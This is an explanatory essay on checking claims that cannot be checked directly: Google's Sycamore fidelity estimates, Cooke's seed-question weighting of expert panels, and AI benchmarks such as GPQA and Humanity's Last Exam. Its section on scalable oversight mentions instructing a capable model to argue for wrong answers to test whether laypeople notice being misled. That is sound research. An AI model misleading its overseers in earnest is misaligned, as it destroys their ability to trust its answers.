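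*Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (Kalai, Rinott and Shoham, 2023) distinguishes two claims made by Google's team. The first was that Sycamore's strings had a fidelity above 0.1%, meaning roughly that more than one run in a thousand was free of error. The second was that a supercomputer would need about 10,000 years to produce strings of similar quality, while Sycamore took about 200 seconds. If the second claim was true, nobody could check the first directly.

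### Why the score needs a simulation

The team measured quality with the linear cross-entropy fidelity. For n qubits it is

F = 2ⁿ × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

where a string's ideal probability is the chance that a perfect machine running the same circuit would produce it. In a random circuit these probabilities are uneven, and some strings are several times as likely as the average. A machine that returns strings at random gets a mean probability of 1/2ⁿ, so F = 0. A perfect machine returns the likelier strings more often. Their mean probability comes to 2/2ⁿ, so F = 1. If a fraction φ of runs is free of error and the rest give random strings, the mean is (2φ + 1 − φ)/2ⁿ and F = φ.

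The formula uses only the strings that came up, but finding the ideal probability of even one of them requires simulating the circuit. The straightforward method stores a number, called an amplitude, for every possible string, so each extra qubit doubles the memory needed. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (Arute, Arya and colleagues, 2019) reports that a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory handled up to 37 qubits. For 53 qubits, it would need 65,536 times as much. Other methods use less memory but take far longer as cycles are added. *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung, 2021) estimates that Google's program would have needed about a million years on the Summit supercomputer to score 3 million strings from a 20-cycle circuit.

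### Patch circuits and elided circuits

Google's team divided the chip's qubits into two halves along a line. In a patch circuit, they left out every two-qubit gate that crossed the line. The halves ran at the same time but never interacted, so a classical computer could simulate each one separately. A run is right only if both halves are right, so the fidelity of the whole circuit is the product of the halves' fidelities. A half of 27 qubits has about 130 million amplitudes, compared with 9 × 10¹⁵ for the full chip.

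In an elided circuit, the team left out only the earliest gates that crossed the line. The later ones still connect the halves, so simulating the circuit takes much more computation than simulating a patch circuit, but much less than simulating the full one. At 20 cycles, the elided circuits kept 408 of the 430 two-qubit gates, the patch circuits kept 395, and both kept all the single-qubit gates.

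Two-qubit gates on Sycamore had an average error of 0.62%, so leaving out 22 of them should raise the fidelity by at most about 15%, and probably by less, since idle qubits also pick up errors. The change makes checking far easier but leaves the task almost as hard for the chip. Unlike the programs that solved planted spin glasses, Sycamore gains no shortcut from the way the test was built, because it carries out whatever gates the circuit contains.

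The simplified circuits could still have a different error rate from full circuits, because a chip might make more errors as its qubits become more entangled. Qubits are entangled when no description of the parts captures the whole. Patch circuits produce no entanglement between the halves, so they can reveal such an effect only by comparison with full circuits. Arute and colleagues calculated that leaving out six gates from a circuit with 50 qubits and 14 cycles cuts the entanglement between the halves from about 25 units to at most 12, but their 53-qubit elided circuits kept enough gates between the halves to bring the entanglement close to that of the full circuit.

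### The estimate for 20 cycles

The team ran all three kinds of circuit on up to 38 qubits with 14 cycles, sizes at which a classical computer could still score the full circuits. On average, the elided circuits had 1.01 times the fidelity of the full circuits, with a standard deviation of 5%. The patch circuits were typically within 5%, and the worst disagreement was 10%, at 34 qubits. Based on this agreement, the team extrapolated to 53 qubits and 20 cycles.

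A second line of support came from multiplying the chances that each component works:

F ≈ ∏(1 − e₁) × ∏(1 − e₂) × ∏(1 − e_r)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the single-qubit and two-qubit gates, and e_r is the error in preparing and reading out a qubit. The formula is number 77 in Google's supplement, and the later dispute refers to it by that number. With the average errors of 0.16%, 0.62% and 3.8%, a 20-cycle circuit should have a fidelity of about

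0.9984¹¹¹³ × 0.9938⁴³⁰ × 0.962⁵³ ≈ 0.15%

Google's team also suggested a rougher calculation, which merges the single-qubit errors into an error of 0.93% per two-qubit gate and gives a predicted fidelity of about 0.23%. The two results differ by half because small differences in error rates add up over some 1,600 components. If every rate were a tenth higher than measured, the predicted fidelity would fall by almost half. Google's published predictions used a separate error rate for each gate and qubit, and Arute and colleagues found that these predictions were within 10 to 20% of the measured fidelities.

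For the hardest circuits, the team ran ten elided versions, recorded 3 million strings from each, and obtained a fidelity of 0.224% ± 0.021%, about six standard errors above 0.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of strings, and the rest from drift in the chip. The extrapolation also had a margin for error, because the full circuits would still have passed 0.1% with half the fidelity of the elided ones. However, it covered several changes at once: more qubits, more cycles, and a different arrangement of two-qubit gates that makes simulation harder.

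### When direct checking became possible

Simulation methods improved much faster than Google's team had expected. Scoring many strings from one circuit repeats much of the same work, so Kalachev and colleagues saved the intermediate results and reused them. With eight graphics processors, they were the first to score the full 53-qubit circuits at 12, 14 and 16 cycles. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reached 20 cycles in *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction*, computing the exact amplitudes of the 3 million strings that Sycamore had produced from one full circuit. The computation took 107,520 processors of a Chinese Sunway supercomputer 8.5 days and cost about 1.5 million yuan.

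| Cycles | Google's estimate | Direct calculation | Random error of the direct figure | Full circuits scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4% | 1.47% | 0.04 points | 10 |
| 14 | 0.9% | 0.94% | 0.04 points | 10 |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.60% | 0.02 points | 10 |
| 20 | 0.224% | 0.191% | 0.058 points | 1 |

At 20 cycles, the two figures agree, since the gap of 0.033 points is about half the combined standard error. But the check is imprecise. The direct figure is more than three standard errors above zero, which confirms that the chip was doing more than producing random strings, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors above Google's threshold of 0.1%. The ten elided circuits are still the stronger evidence that the fidelity passed that threshold. One direct check also can't show whether the missing gates raised the elided circuits' fidelity by 15%. Dividing 0.224% by 1.15 gives 0.195%, which is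 very close to what Liu and colleagues found, but the random error is too large for this match to be strong evidence of such a bias. At 12 to 16 cycles, the direct figures matched or slightly exceeded Google's estimates, which is evidence against it.

Another advantage of these checks is that Google's team published the strings before anyone could score them, so it could not have adjusted the chip to raise the score.

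The same progress overturned the estimate of how hard the task was for other computers, though the estimate of how well the chip performed held up. By 2021, according to Kalai and colleagues, other groups had found classical algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than those used for the 10,000-year estimate. Google's team had mainly extrapolated the running time of one algorithm, and the planar spin-glass problems on D-Wave's machine had looked hard for a similar reason.

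A good cross-entropy score does not prove that a solver sampled from the whole circuit. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm by Gao and others that splits a circuit into parts, much as the patch circuits do, and simulates them separately. In 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor, it scored 0.0185% on the 20-cycle task, about 8% of Google's score. The score is a sound measure for a chip that simply runs its gates but less reliable for a solver designed to raise it.

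### The dispute over the error model

Kalai had long argued that noisy quantum machines could not achieve quantum supremacy, and the 2023 paper says this may have biased his judgement. One of its complaints is that the strings do not fit a simple model in which each run is either perfect or random. Google's team replied that this model was a great simplification and that the score does not depend on it. The critics agree about the score, so the complaint has little bearing on the fidelity estimate.

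Kalai and colleagues object that formula 77 worked too well, since it treats errors as independent although something in a chip's surroundings could affect many qubits at once. Google's team answered that it knew each error rate to within about 20%, and that independent mistakes of that size mostly cancel. For 53 qubits and 14 cycles, it expected the prediction to be off by about 8.6%. Kalai and colleagues replied that a slight bias would make the prediction much less accurate. In their example, each true rate is 20% higher than measured with probability 55% and 20% lower with probability 45%, which they said would cause a deviation of roughly 50%. That figure seems to be a mistake, because the true rates would average only 2% above the measured ones. With about 5.2 expected errors per run, this would shift the prediction by about 10%. A larger bias could still make the prediction badly wrong.

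The complaint about calibration matters more for the match between the simplified and full circuits. Before scoring, Google's team adjusted its mathematical description of each two-qubit gate to fit how the gate had behaved in tests on one and two qubits. Without these adjustments the score falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues found them closer to the best possible values for the whole circuit than they would expect from tuning each gate locally. Google's team said that most of the adjustment corrects for known differences in the qubits' frequencies, but it kept the exact procedure secret. If it had tuned the descriptions on circuits it could simulate, those circuits might have scored better than the ones it couldn't, and so been poor guides to the hardest ones. The best evidence against this comes from Kalachev and colleagues, who directly calculated scores for nearly 200 circuits that Google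 had not scored, and found that the results agreed with the formula. Kalai and colleagues concede that this weakens their concern.

The patch circuits have fewer gates, so they should have scored about 10% higher than the full circuits, but the two scored the same. Arute and colleagues suggest this happened because they had optimised the two-qubit gates for full operation. The critics find this unconvincing, because the two kinds of circuit differ in only a few gates, which don't involve most of the qubits. Whatever the cause, the scores agreed because two effects cancelled, and nobody had shown that they would still cancel at 20 cycles. The two halves of the patch circuit also had very different fidelities at 20 cycles, 0.026 and 0.070, which multiply to about 0.18%.

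Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025) re-examined the formula in *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*. Google had not released the individual error rates of the two-qubit gates, so they read them off a figure in the original article. They could not reproduce Google's predictions with these rates, and two files of readout errors that Google had released a year apart disagreed substantially. For single halves of the 53-qubit patch circuits, the measured fidelity differed from the formula's prediction by as much as 40 to 50%, while the product of the two halves' fidelities stayed within 5 to 10% of it. They conclude that the 2019 claims are not conclusive, even for 10 to 20 qubits. The error model therefore supports the estimate less strongly than Google's team claimed. The findings do not affect the agreement between the elided circuits and the direct calculations, which does not use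 the formula.

### Chips that nobody can check

Other teams have repeated the method. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) compares the three kinds of circuit on a chip at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), using 15 to 56 qubits and 10 cycles. Patch circuits had on average 1.05 times the fidelity of full ones, and elided circuits 1.10 times. The error model has been less accurate on other chips. On a later USTC chip, Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann found that formula 77 gave fidelities between 1.2 and 3.7 times the measured ones. The USTC team's refined model, which adds errors from idle qubits and from preparing the starting state, came close at 31 qubits but gave only 0.5 to 0.7 times the measured value at 83. Builders therefore have better reason to estimate a new chip's performance on uncheckable circuits from slightly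 simplified versions of those circuits than from a formula that fitted another chip.

Google's newer chip, Willow, ran random circuits with 40 layers of gates in 2024. The company estimated that a classical computer with limited memory would take about 10²⁵ years to simulate them. Aaronson (2024), in *The Google Willow thing*, points out that checking the output directly would take just as long, so the evidence again relies on extrapolation from smaller circuits. He sees no reason to doubt it, but he has argued for years that researchers should design experiments whose results are easy to verify. The Sycamore checks support extrapolating from circuits that Google could score to somewhat larger ones, but Willow's circuits are much further from anything that anyone has checked.

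To make such extrapolations easier to trust, Kalai and colleagues recommend that a team finish calibrating, then draw new random circuits, then run the chip. In 2019, Google's team chose its random single-qubit gates before calibrating and used the same gates for full, elided and patch circuits of every size.

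## Calibration questions for panels of human experts

Engineers and officials often need a number that nobody can measure in time, such as how many pumps in a nuclear plant will fail or how far the sea will rise this century. They can ask experts, but the experts usually disagree. Google's team could run Sycamore on slightly simplified versions of its hardest circuits, but few of these estimates have a simplified version to try first. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues therefore score experts on seed questions, which are other questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. The scores determine how much each expert's answers to the target questions count. Cooke called the method the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. It was a key aid to decisions during the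 1995 to 2018 volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019).

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) advises analysts to ask only about things that someone could in principle observe. An analyst who wants the failure rate of a pump asks how many of 1,000,000 motor-driven pumps with a given power rating would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous running. The expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first number, an even chance that it lies below the second, and a 5% chance that it lies above the third. Because such an answer is not simply right or wrong, seed questions (those with known answers) match the target questions in difficulty if the true values fall within an expert's ranges equally often on both.

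### Scoring the experts

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the true values should fall into these intervals with shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Write s for the shares actually observed among N seeds. The gap between the two is the relative information

I(s, p) = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero when the shares agree exactly. For an accurate expert and independent seeds, 2N × I(s, p) follows approximately a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as the value observed.

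Suppose an expert answers ten seeds, and the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four intervals. Then

I = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.555 − 0.243 ≈ 0.311

so 2N × I is about 6.2 and the calibration score is about 0.10. An accurate expert would do this badly, or worse, about one time in ten. The best possible score on ten seeds is 0.83, for a split of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

The score is sensitive to both individual values and the number of seeds. Without one of the two values that fell below the 5% quantile, this expert would score 0.27. With 20 seeds falling in the same proportions, the score would be 0.006, because the same rate of misses is less likely to arise by chance over more seeds. Analysts therefore cannot directly compare scores based on different numbers of seeds, so they use the smaller N in the formula for both.

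An expert can be well calibrated and still say little, by giving very wide ranges. The information score measures how concentrated the answers are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true value if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that interval (or evenly on a logarithmic scale). If the panel's answers run from 100 to 200, the extended interval runs from 90 to 210. An expert who answers 140, 150 and 160 gets

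2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 × 120/50) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 × 120/10) ≈ 1.31

where 120 is the width of the whole interval and 50 and 10 are the widths of the expert's outer and inner intervals. Answers of 145, 150 and 155, half as wide, would score 1.92. The true value plays almost no part in this, so anyone can earn a high information score by sounding sure.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. For three invented experts:

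| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.130 | 30% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 69% |
| C | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 1% |

Calibration affects the weights more than information does, because it can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information seldom varies by more than a factor of three. Expert C's narrow ranges therefore can't make up for how often the expert was wrong. The analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting combination on the seed questions as though it were one more expert, and keeps the value that scores highest. The final answer to a target question is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

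Experts who know the rule might shade their answers to gain influence. Cooke proved that experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they believe, but the proof concerns averages over many seeds. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts have an incentive to be honest about each one. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) report that critics think experts can gain weight by manipulating their quantiles. Calibration scores for ten seeds give this some support. If all ten true values fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is 0.55, and one miss at each end would raise it to 0.83. An expert who expected to be right every time could therefore gain by missing twice on purpose. Such tactics would also make answers to the seeds a worse guide to answers on the targets. The 1999 guide lets analysts leave the seeds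 unmarked among the other questions, which makes the tactic harder.

*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) defends scoring answers as a set by comparing two imaginary weather forecasters. Each gives 1,000 forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than a 50% chance and always rains on the others. A common rule that scores each forecast separately gives the second a higher score (0.835 against 0.665), although that forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. The classical model ranks the first higher. However, the second would be more useful to someone who only had to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The classical model therefore measures only one kind of reliability, which is whether stated probabilities can be taken at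 face value.

### Choosing the seeds

The 1999 guide sorts seeds in two ways. Domain seeds come from the expert's own field, and adjacent seeds from a neighbouring field in which the expert can make an educated guess. Predictions concern values that do not exist yet, and retrodictions concern values that exist but that the expert does not know. Cooke and Goossens give each combination a rough rating:

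| | Predictions | Retrodictions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | +++ | ++ |
| Adjacent | ++ | + |

Domain predictions are the most similar to the target questions and the hardest to produce. The guide advises against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Wrocław, Poland. In one experiment, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge.

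For a panel that covers several sub-fields, the guide requires at least ten seeds in each, drawn from several independent experiments. It also says the analyst should not tell the experts where a seed's data came from, because experts in a small field tend to know of current experiments. If possible, the analyst should not know the true values while questioning the experts.

When measurements of the target quantity exist at another scale, analysts can use them as seeds. A Dutch study of flood defences needed the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. Its seeds were measured values of the same ratio at about 2 metres. Google extrapolated in the same way from 14 cycles to 20, but the flood study had no series of increasing levels to show whether the experts' accuracy held steady as the water rose. Toxicologists face a wider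 gap because they cannot measure lethal doses in people and must use measurements from other species.

Seed questions can also fail to draw on what the experts know. In a study of space debris, analysts asked experts how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, then asked them to forecast the flow of debris over the following ten years. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) calls these seed questions unsuccessful. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and answered as if the number grew steadily, but it varied randomly from year to year. Their scores were therefore little evidence of how well they could judge future debris.

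Often the only calibration questions available are adjacent retrodictions, the lowest-rated kind. The 1999 guide justifies them by supposing that experts who do well on them also do well on the targets, but concedes that there is "no direct proof of this supposition at present". Its supporting evidence is that experienced people do better on such questions than inexperienced ones, as the teachers did. This shows that the questions measure something about expertise, but not that the best of eight experienced specialists on adjacent questions will also be the best on the targets. In their 2008 paper, Cooke and Goossens ask whoever commissioned the study whether an expert who was confidently wrong on the seeds should have as much influence as one who was accurate and precise. If no relevant seeds exist, they advise the analyst to give up on performance weights and choose a less ambitious goal,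 such as surveying the experts' views.

Their question is a good argument for weighting experts by their performance on seeds, but weighting works as long as experts who do better on seeds also tend to do better on targets. Analysts also use seeds to validate the combined answer, by checking that its 90% ranges contain about 90% of the true values. They can conclude that the ranges will do as well on the targets only if the seeds fully match them.

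### Do the weights work on fresh seeds?

Experts' performance on seed questions varies widely. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. Weighting all experts equally can also perform very poorly. When one panel estimated how fast radioactive particles settle on the ground, the true value lay above the equal-weight median for 13 of its 14 seeds. The equal-weight combination had a calibration score of 0.001, compared with 0.52 for the performance-weighted one.

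Cooke and Goossens (2008) compiled data from 45 panels, with 521 experts and about 67,000 elicited distributions. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than both the equal-weight combination and the best single expert. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert, who had received all the weight. But the analysts set the weights and the cutoff using the same calibration questions on which they then scored the combination. This favours performance weights, just as a model usually does better on the data used to fit it.

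To test the method on seeds that played no part in setting the weights, Clemen removed one seed at a time, recomputed the weights from the others, and predicted the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and would do at least that well 21% of the time if each study were a coin toss. Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but thought the test unfair. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, and another 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two have equal weights, and their combination gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same happens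 with each toss, so the ten outcomes together get a probability about a hundred times lower than under the original combination.

The example overstates the problem, because an exact five-five split is the worst case. If the tosses are independent, then averaged over all possible runs, the test gives the right score per toss for a combination built on nine tosses and used on a new one. It may still be biased for Cooke's calibration score, which is calculated from the predictions as a set instead of by adding up a score for each.

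In his own test, Cooke split the seeds of 13 larger studies in half, set the weights on each half and scored them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 runs. Cooke gives the probability of this result as 0.0012 if the two methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047. The two runs from each study also share the same experts, so the 26 runs are not independent trials.

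Later researchers reached conflicting results. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one seed at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the 2008 database, and that nobody had reported checking their program against the standard software. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every division of the seeds in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected a few errors in that program and applied it to the 33 studies done after 2006. They preferred to set the weights on 80% of the seeds, because those weights are fairly stable and resemble the ones the full study would use.

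| Seeds used to set the weights | Seeds used to test them | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| All but one | The one left out | 9 of 14 studies |
| Half | The other half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Every possible subset | The rest | 45 of 62 studies |
| 80% | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins in 33 would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the advantage is much smaller on fresh seeds than on the original ones. The performance-weighted combination scored on average 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight one on the original seeds, and about 1.4 times as high on fresh seeds.

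That remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On fresh seeds, the performance-weighted combinations were twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration scores were about 25% lower. Colson and Cooke regard the loss as small, since calibration scores within a panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands. But most of the 33 studies had about ten seeds, so the test sets contained only two or three, too few to reveal poor calibration that would show up in a longer test, as the drop from 0.10 to 0.006 showed. Someone who mainly wants ranges they can trust on a question nobody can check therefore has some reason to prefer equal weights, though someone who has to act on the answer may accept slightly less accurate ranges if they are much narrower.

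Results also varied widely between studies. On held-out seeds, the ratio of performance weights' combined score to equal weights' ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5, and it did not correlate with the number of seeds in a study. The best predictor of the ratio was the calibration of the panel's best expert. For a panel of ten experts on ice sheets, performance weights scored 0.62 on the 11 seeds and equal weights scored 0.25. On held-out seeds, equal weights did better, with a ratio of 0.88. Colson and Cooke suggest that in such a case the analyst might choose equal weights.

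### From seeds to targets

All of these tests predict seeds from other seeds. They show that differences between experts usually persist from one checkable question to another, but no scores on checkable questions can show that the differences persist on the targets. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test would require observing the targets, which is rarely possible.

Weather forecasts give one reason to expect experts to be less well calibrated on the targets than on the seeds. For six years, Dutch forecasters gave probabilities for rain, visibility and wind speed over five successive six-hour periods. According to the 1999 guide by Cooke and Goossens, their forecasts were much better calibrated for the first 12 hours than for later periods. Scores on the first two periods would therefore have overstated their calibration on the rest. Seeds have to resolve during the study, but the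 targets of many expert panels lie years ahead.

In another study in the guide, younger project managers at a Dutch organisation judged the chances of project proposals better than their older colleagues did. But a larger share of the younger managers' projects were in the Netherlands, where projects are more predictable than abroad. Cooke's method guards against such differences by asking every expert the same seed questions, though a question in one expert's field may still be only adjacent to another's.

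In one study, the targets did become known. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a Dutch property investment firm gave quantiles for office rents. The 16 seeds were quarterly rent indices for prime offices in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht, and the 15 targets were the rents of buildings that the firm managed. A year later, the analysts retrieved the actual rents.

One of the 26 split-half runs in the paper by Cooke appears to use these targets, because the scores for its first half agree with those of the 16 seeds. On the other half, weights set on the seeds had a calibration score of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, and were four times as informative. The combined scores were 0.235 and 0.030, respectively. The weights set on the seeds had all gone to one portfolio manager. Weights set on the later rents seem to have gone to the same person, since their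 scores on the seeds were the same as that manager's.

This is direct evidence that an advantage on seeds can carry over to targets. Here, unlike in the average cross-validation, the performance weights were also better calibrated. But the evidence comes from a single panel whose seeds were unusually close to the targets. Both sets of questions concerned Dutch rents, and the outcomes came at most a year after the forecasts. Rents in one market also tend to move together, so 15 rents amount to fewer than 15 independent results. The weighting was also sensitive to individual seeds. When Cooke and Goossens removed the seeds one at a time, 8 of the 16 removals changed the combined forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another.

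## GPQA and other exam questions written by specialists

Cooke's analysts ask experts seed questions whose answers only the analysts know. Some AI researchers reverse these roles, so that specialists hold the answer key and people without their training try to get right answers from an AI system. For example, a lawyer can't check whether a proposed chemical synthesis would work, but a chemist can. An experimenter can therefore watch how the lawyer handles the AI system's advice and then ask the chemist to mark the result.

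The solver in such an experiment consists of the layperson, the AI system and the rules by which they work together. The test tasks are questions that specialists can answer, while the target tasks are questions that an AI system can answer better than any specialist, so nobody has an answer key.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the design and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Her example was health advice from the language model GPT-3, which had absorbed more information about illness than the people who answer health questions on Reddit. The less capable group has to get the model to give advice as good as doctors would give, without their help. If doctors supplied some of the training data, researchers would learn little from the experiment about cases where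 there are no doctors to ask.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. They used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions, whose answer keys took the place of the experts. The MMLU questions come largely from practice exams, from school to professional level. The QuALITY questions are about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. For each set, five people answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a language model, then another 100 without it.

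| Share answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, participants closed a little over half the gap to the experts on both sets. But on MMLU the model scored no higher than the participants when asked directly, so it did not fall between them and the experts as sandwiching requires. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five participants on each set. These two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, which breaks the design's assumption that the model has something participants lack. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out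 makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would not be possible on a target task, though their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the questions.

Someone acting on an answer they can't check also needs to know when to trust it. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, 88% of the most confident answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims. Their confidence was less reliable on MMLU, perhaps because they had nothing to look up, whereas on QuALITY they could ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story.

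*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used QuALITY to test debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge who has not read the story chooses between them. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The judges lacked only a text that they could easily have understood if they had been allowed to read it, whereas a lawyer given a chemistry textbook still couldn't mark a chemist's work.

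### How GPQA was written

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of questions on which the gap takes years of study to close. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, David Rein and colleagues introduced it in November 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They built it in five steps.

1. A specialist writes a question with four possible answers and explains the right one.
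2. Another specialist in the same field answers the question and comments on it.
3. The writer revises the question.
4. A third specialist answers the revised version.
5. Three highly trained people from other fields try it, with free use of the web. They spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average and earned large bonuses for right answers.

Before Rein and colleagues removed any questions, specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist described having made a mistake. Counting these as agreements raises the rate to 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 74%. People from other fields scored 34%, which is what one would expect if they knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of being right.

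Most tests of AI systems use GPQA's Diamond subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, describes these as questions that both specialists, but at most one of three non-specialists, answered correctly. Rein and colleagues also included questions that one specialist answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists human scores on Diamond of 65% for specialists and 34% for non-specialists, but those are the scores on the full GPQA set.

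The same people's scores on Diamond are not a sound substitute, because their answers decided which questions it includes. A question that each non-specialist has a 50% chance of answering correctly passes the rule for non-specialists half the time, and one on which they all guess passes 84% of the time. A fresh group of non-specialists would therefore do somewhat better on Diamond than the original group did, and a fresh group of specialists somewhat worse.

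In 2023 the best GPT-4-based method that Rein and colleagues tried scored 39% on GPQA, well below specialists, and the benchmark looked like good material for supervision experiments with the stronger models to come. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond. Specialists can still supply the answer key, but the best models no longer score between laypeople and specialists. Experimenters can use a weaker model or instruct a strong one to argue for wrong answers. The second method still tests whether laypeople can tell when a capable model is misleading them.

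That score is also about as high as the answer key allows. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of five datasets for research on supervision, expert validators marked seven of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question's writer. For several of the seven, one of the original specialists had already expressed doubt. The other 191 questions make up 96.5% of the set, and a score of 96% is about 190 questions. A model could improve on that mainly by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

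The datasets in *FindTheFlaws* are for experiments in which someone judges a worked solution instead of just an answer. For each of the 191 questions, specialists checked a step-by-step solution and another containing an error. They tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool someone with little training in the subject. Seventeen of the 20 specialists had a PhD in a relevant field. Because the errors are labelled, an experimenter can tell whether a supervisor found the real mistake or rejected the solution for a bad reason. But specialists wrote these errors with a human reader in mind, and an AI system's own mistakes may look different, just as spin-glass problems built around a planted answer differed from random ones.

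### How an admission filter lowers a score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. To keep the exam difficult, the organisers tried each question on several leading language models before a person reviewed it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reduced these to the final set.

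This is an admission filter. Suppose a model solves half the candidate questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The model tries each question once, and the builder keeps the ones it fails.

| Kind of question | Solved | Share of candidates | Share of the finished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Harder | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Expected score | | 50% | 18% |

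The model fails 10% of the easier questions and 90% of the harder ones, so harder questions outnumber easier ones nine to one in the finished test. If the same model takes that test, it should solve 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, even though it has not become any worse. If the builder keeps only questions that the model fails twice, its expected score is about 11%. The model's accuracy on new, unfiltered questions of the same sort is 50%, so a chemist who took it to be 18% would underestimate it by 32 points.

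The first scores on the exam ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the scores were low partly by design. They explain that the scores were above zero because models answer inconsistently, as in the example. They chose not to keep filtering questions until the scores reached zero, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

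The filter affects other solvers differently. Suppose a new model also solves half the candidates, independently of which ones the old model solved. The new model will score 50% on the finished test and the old one 18%, though they are equally good on the whole pool. Real models share much of their training data, so the gap would usually be smaller. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of science tasks written by experts, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, and it expects the test to be biased against those models.

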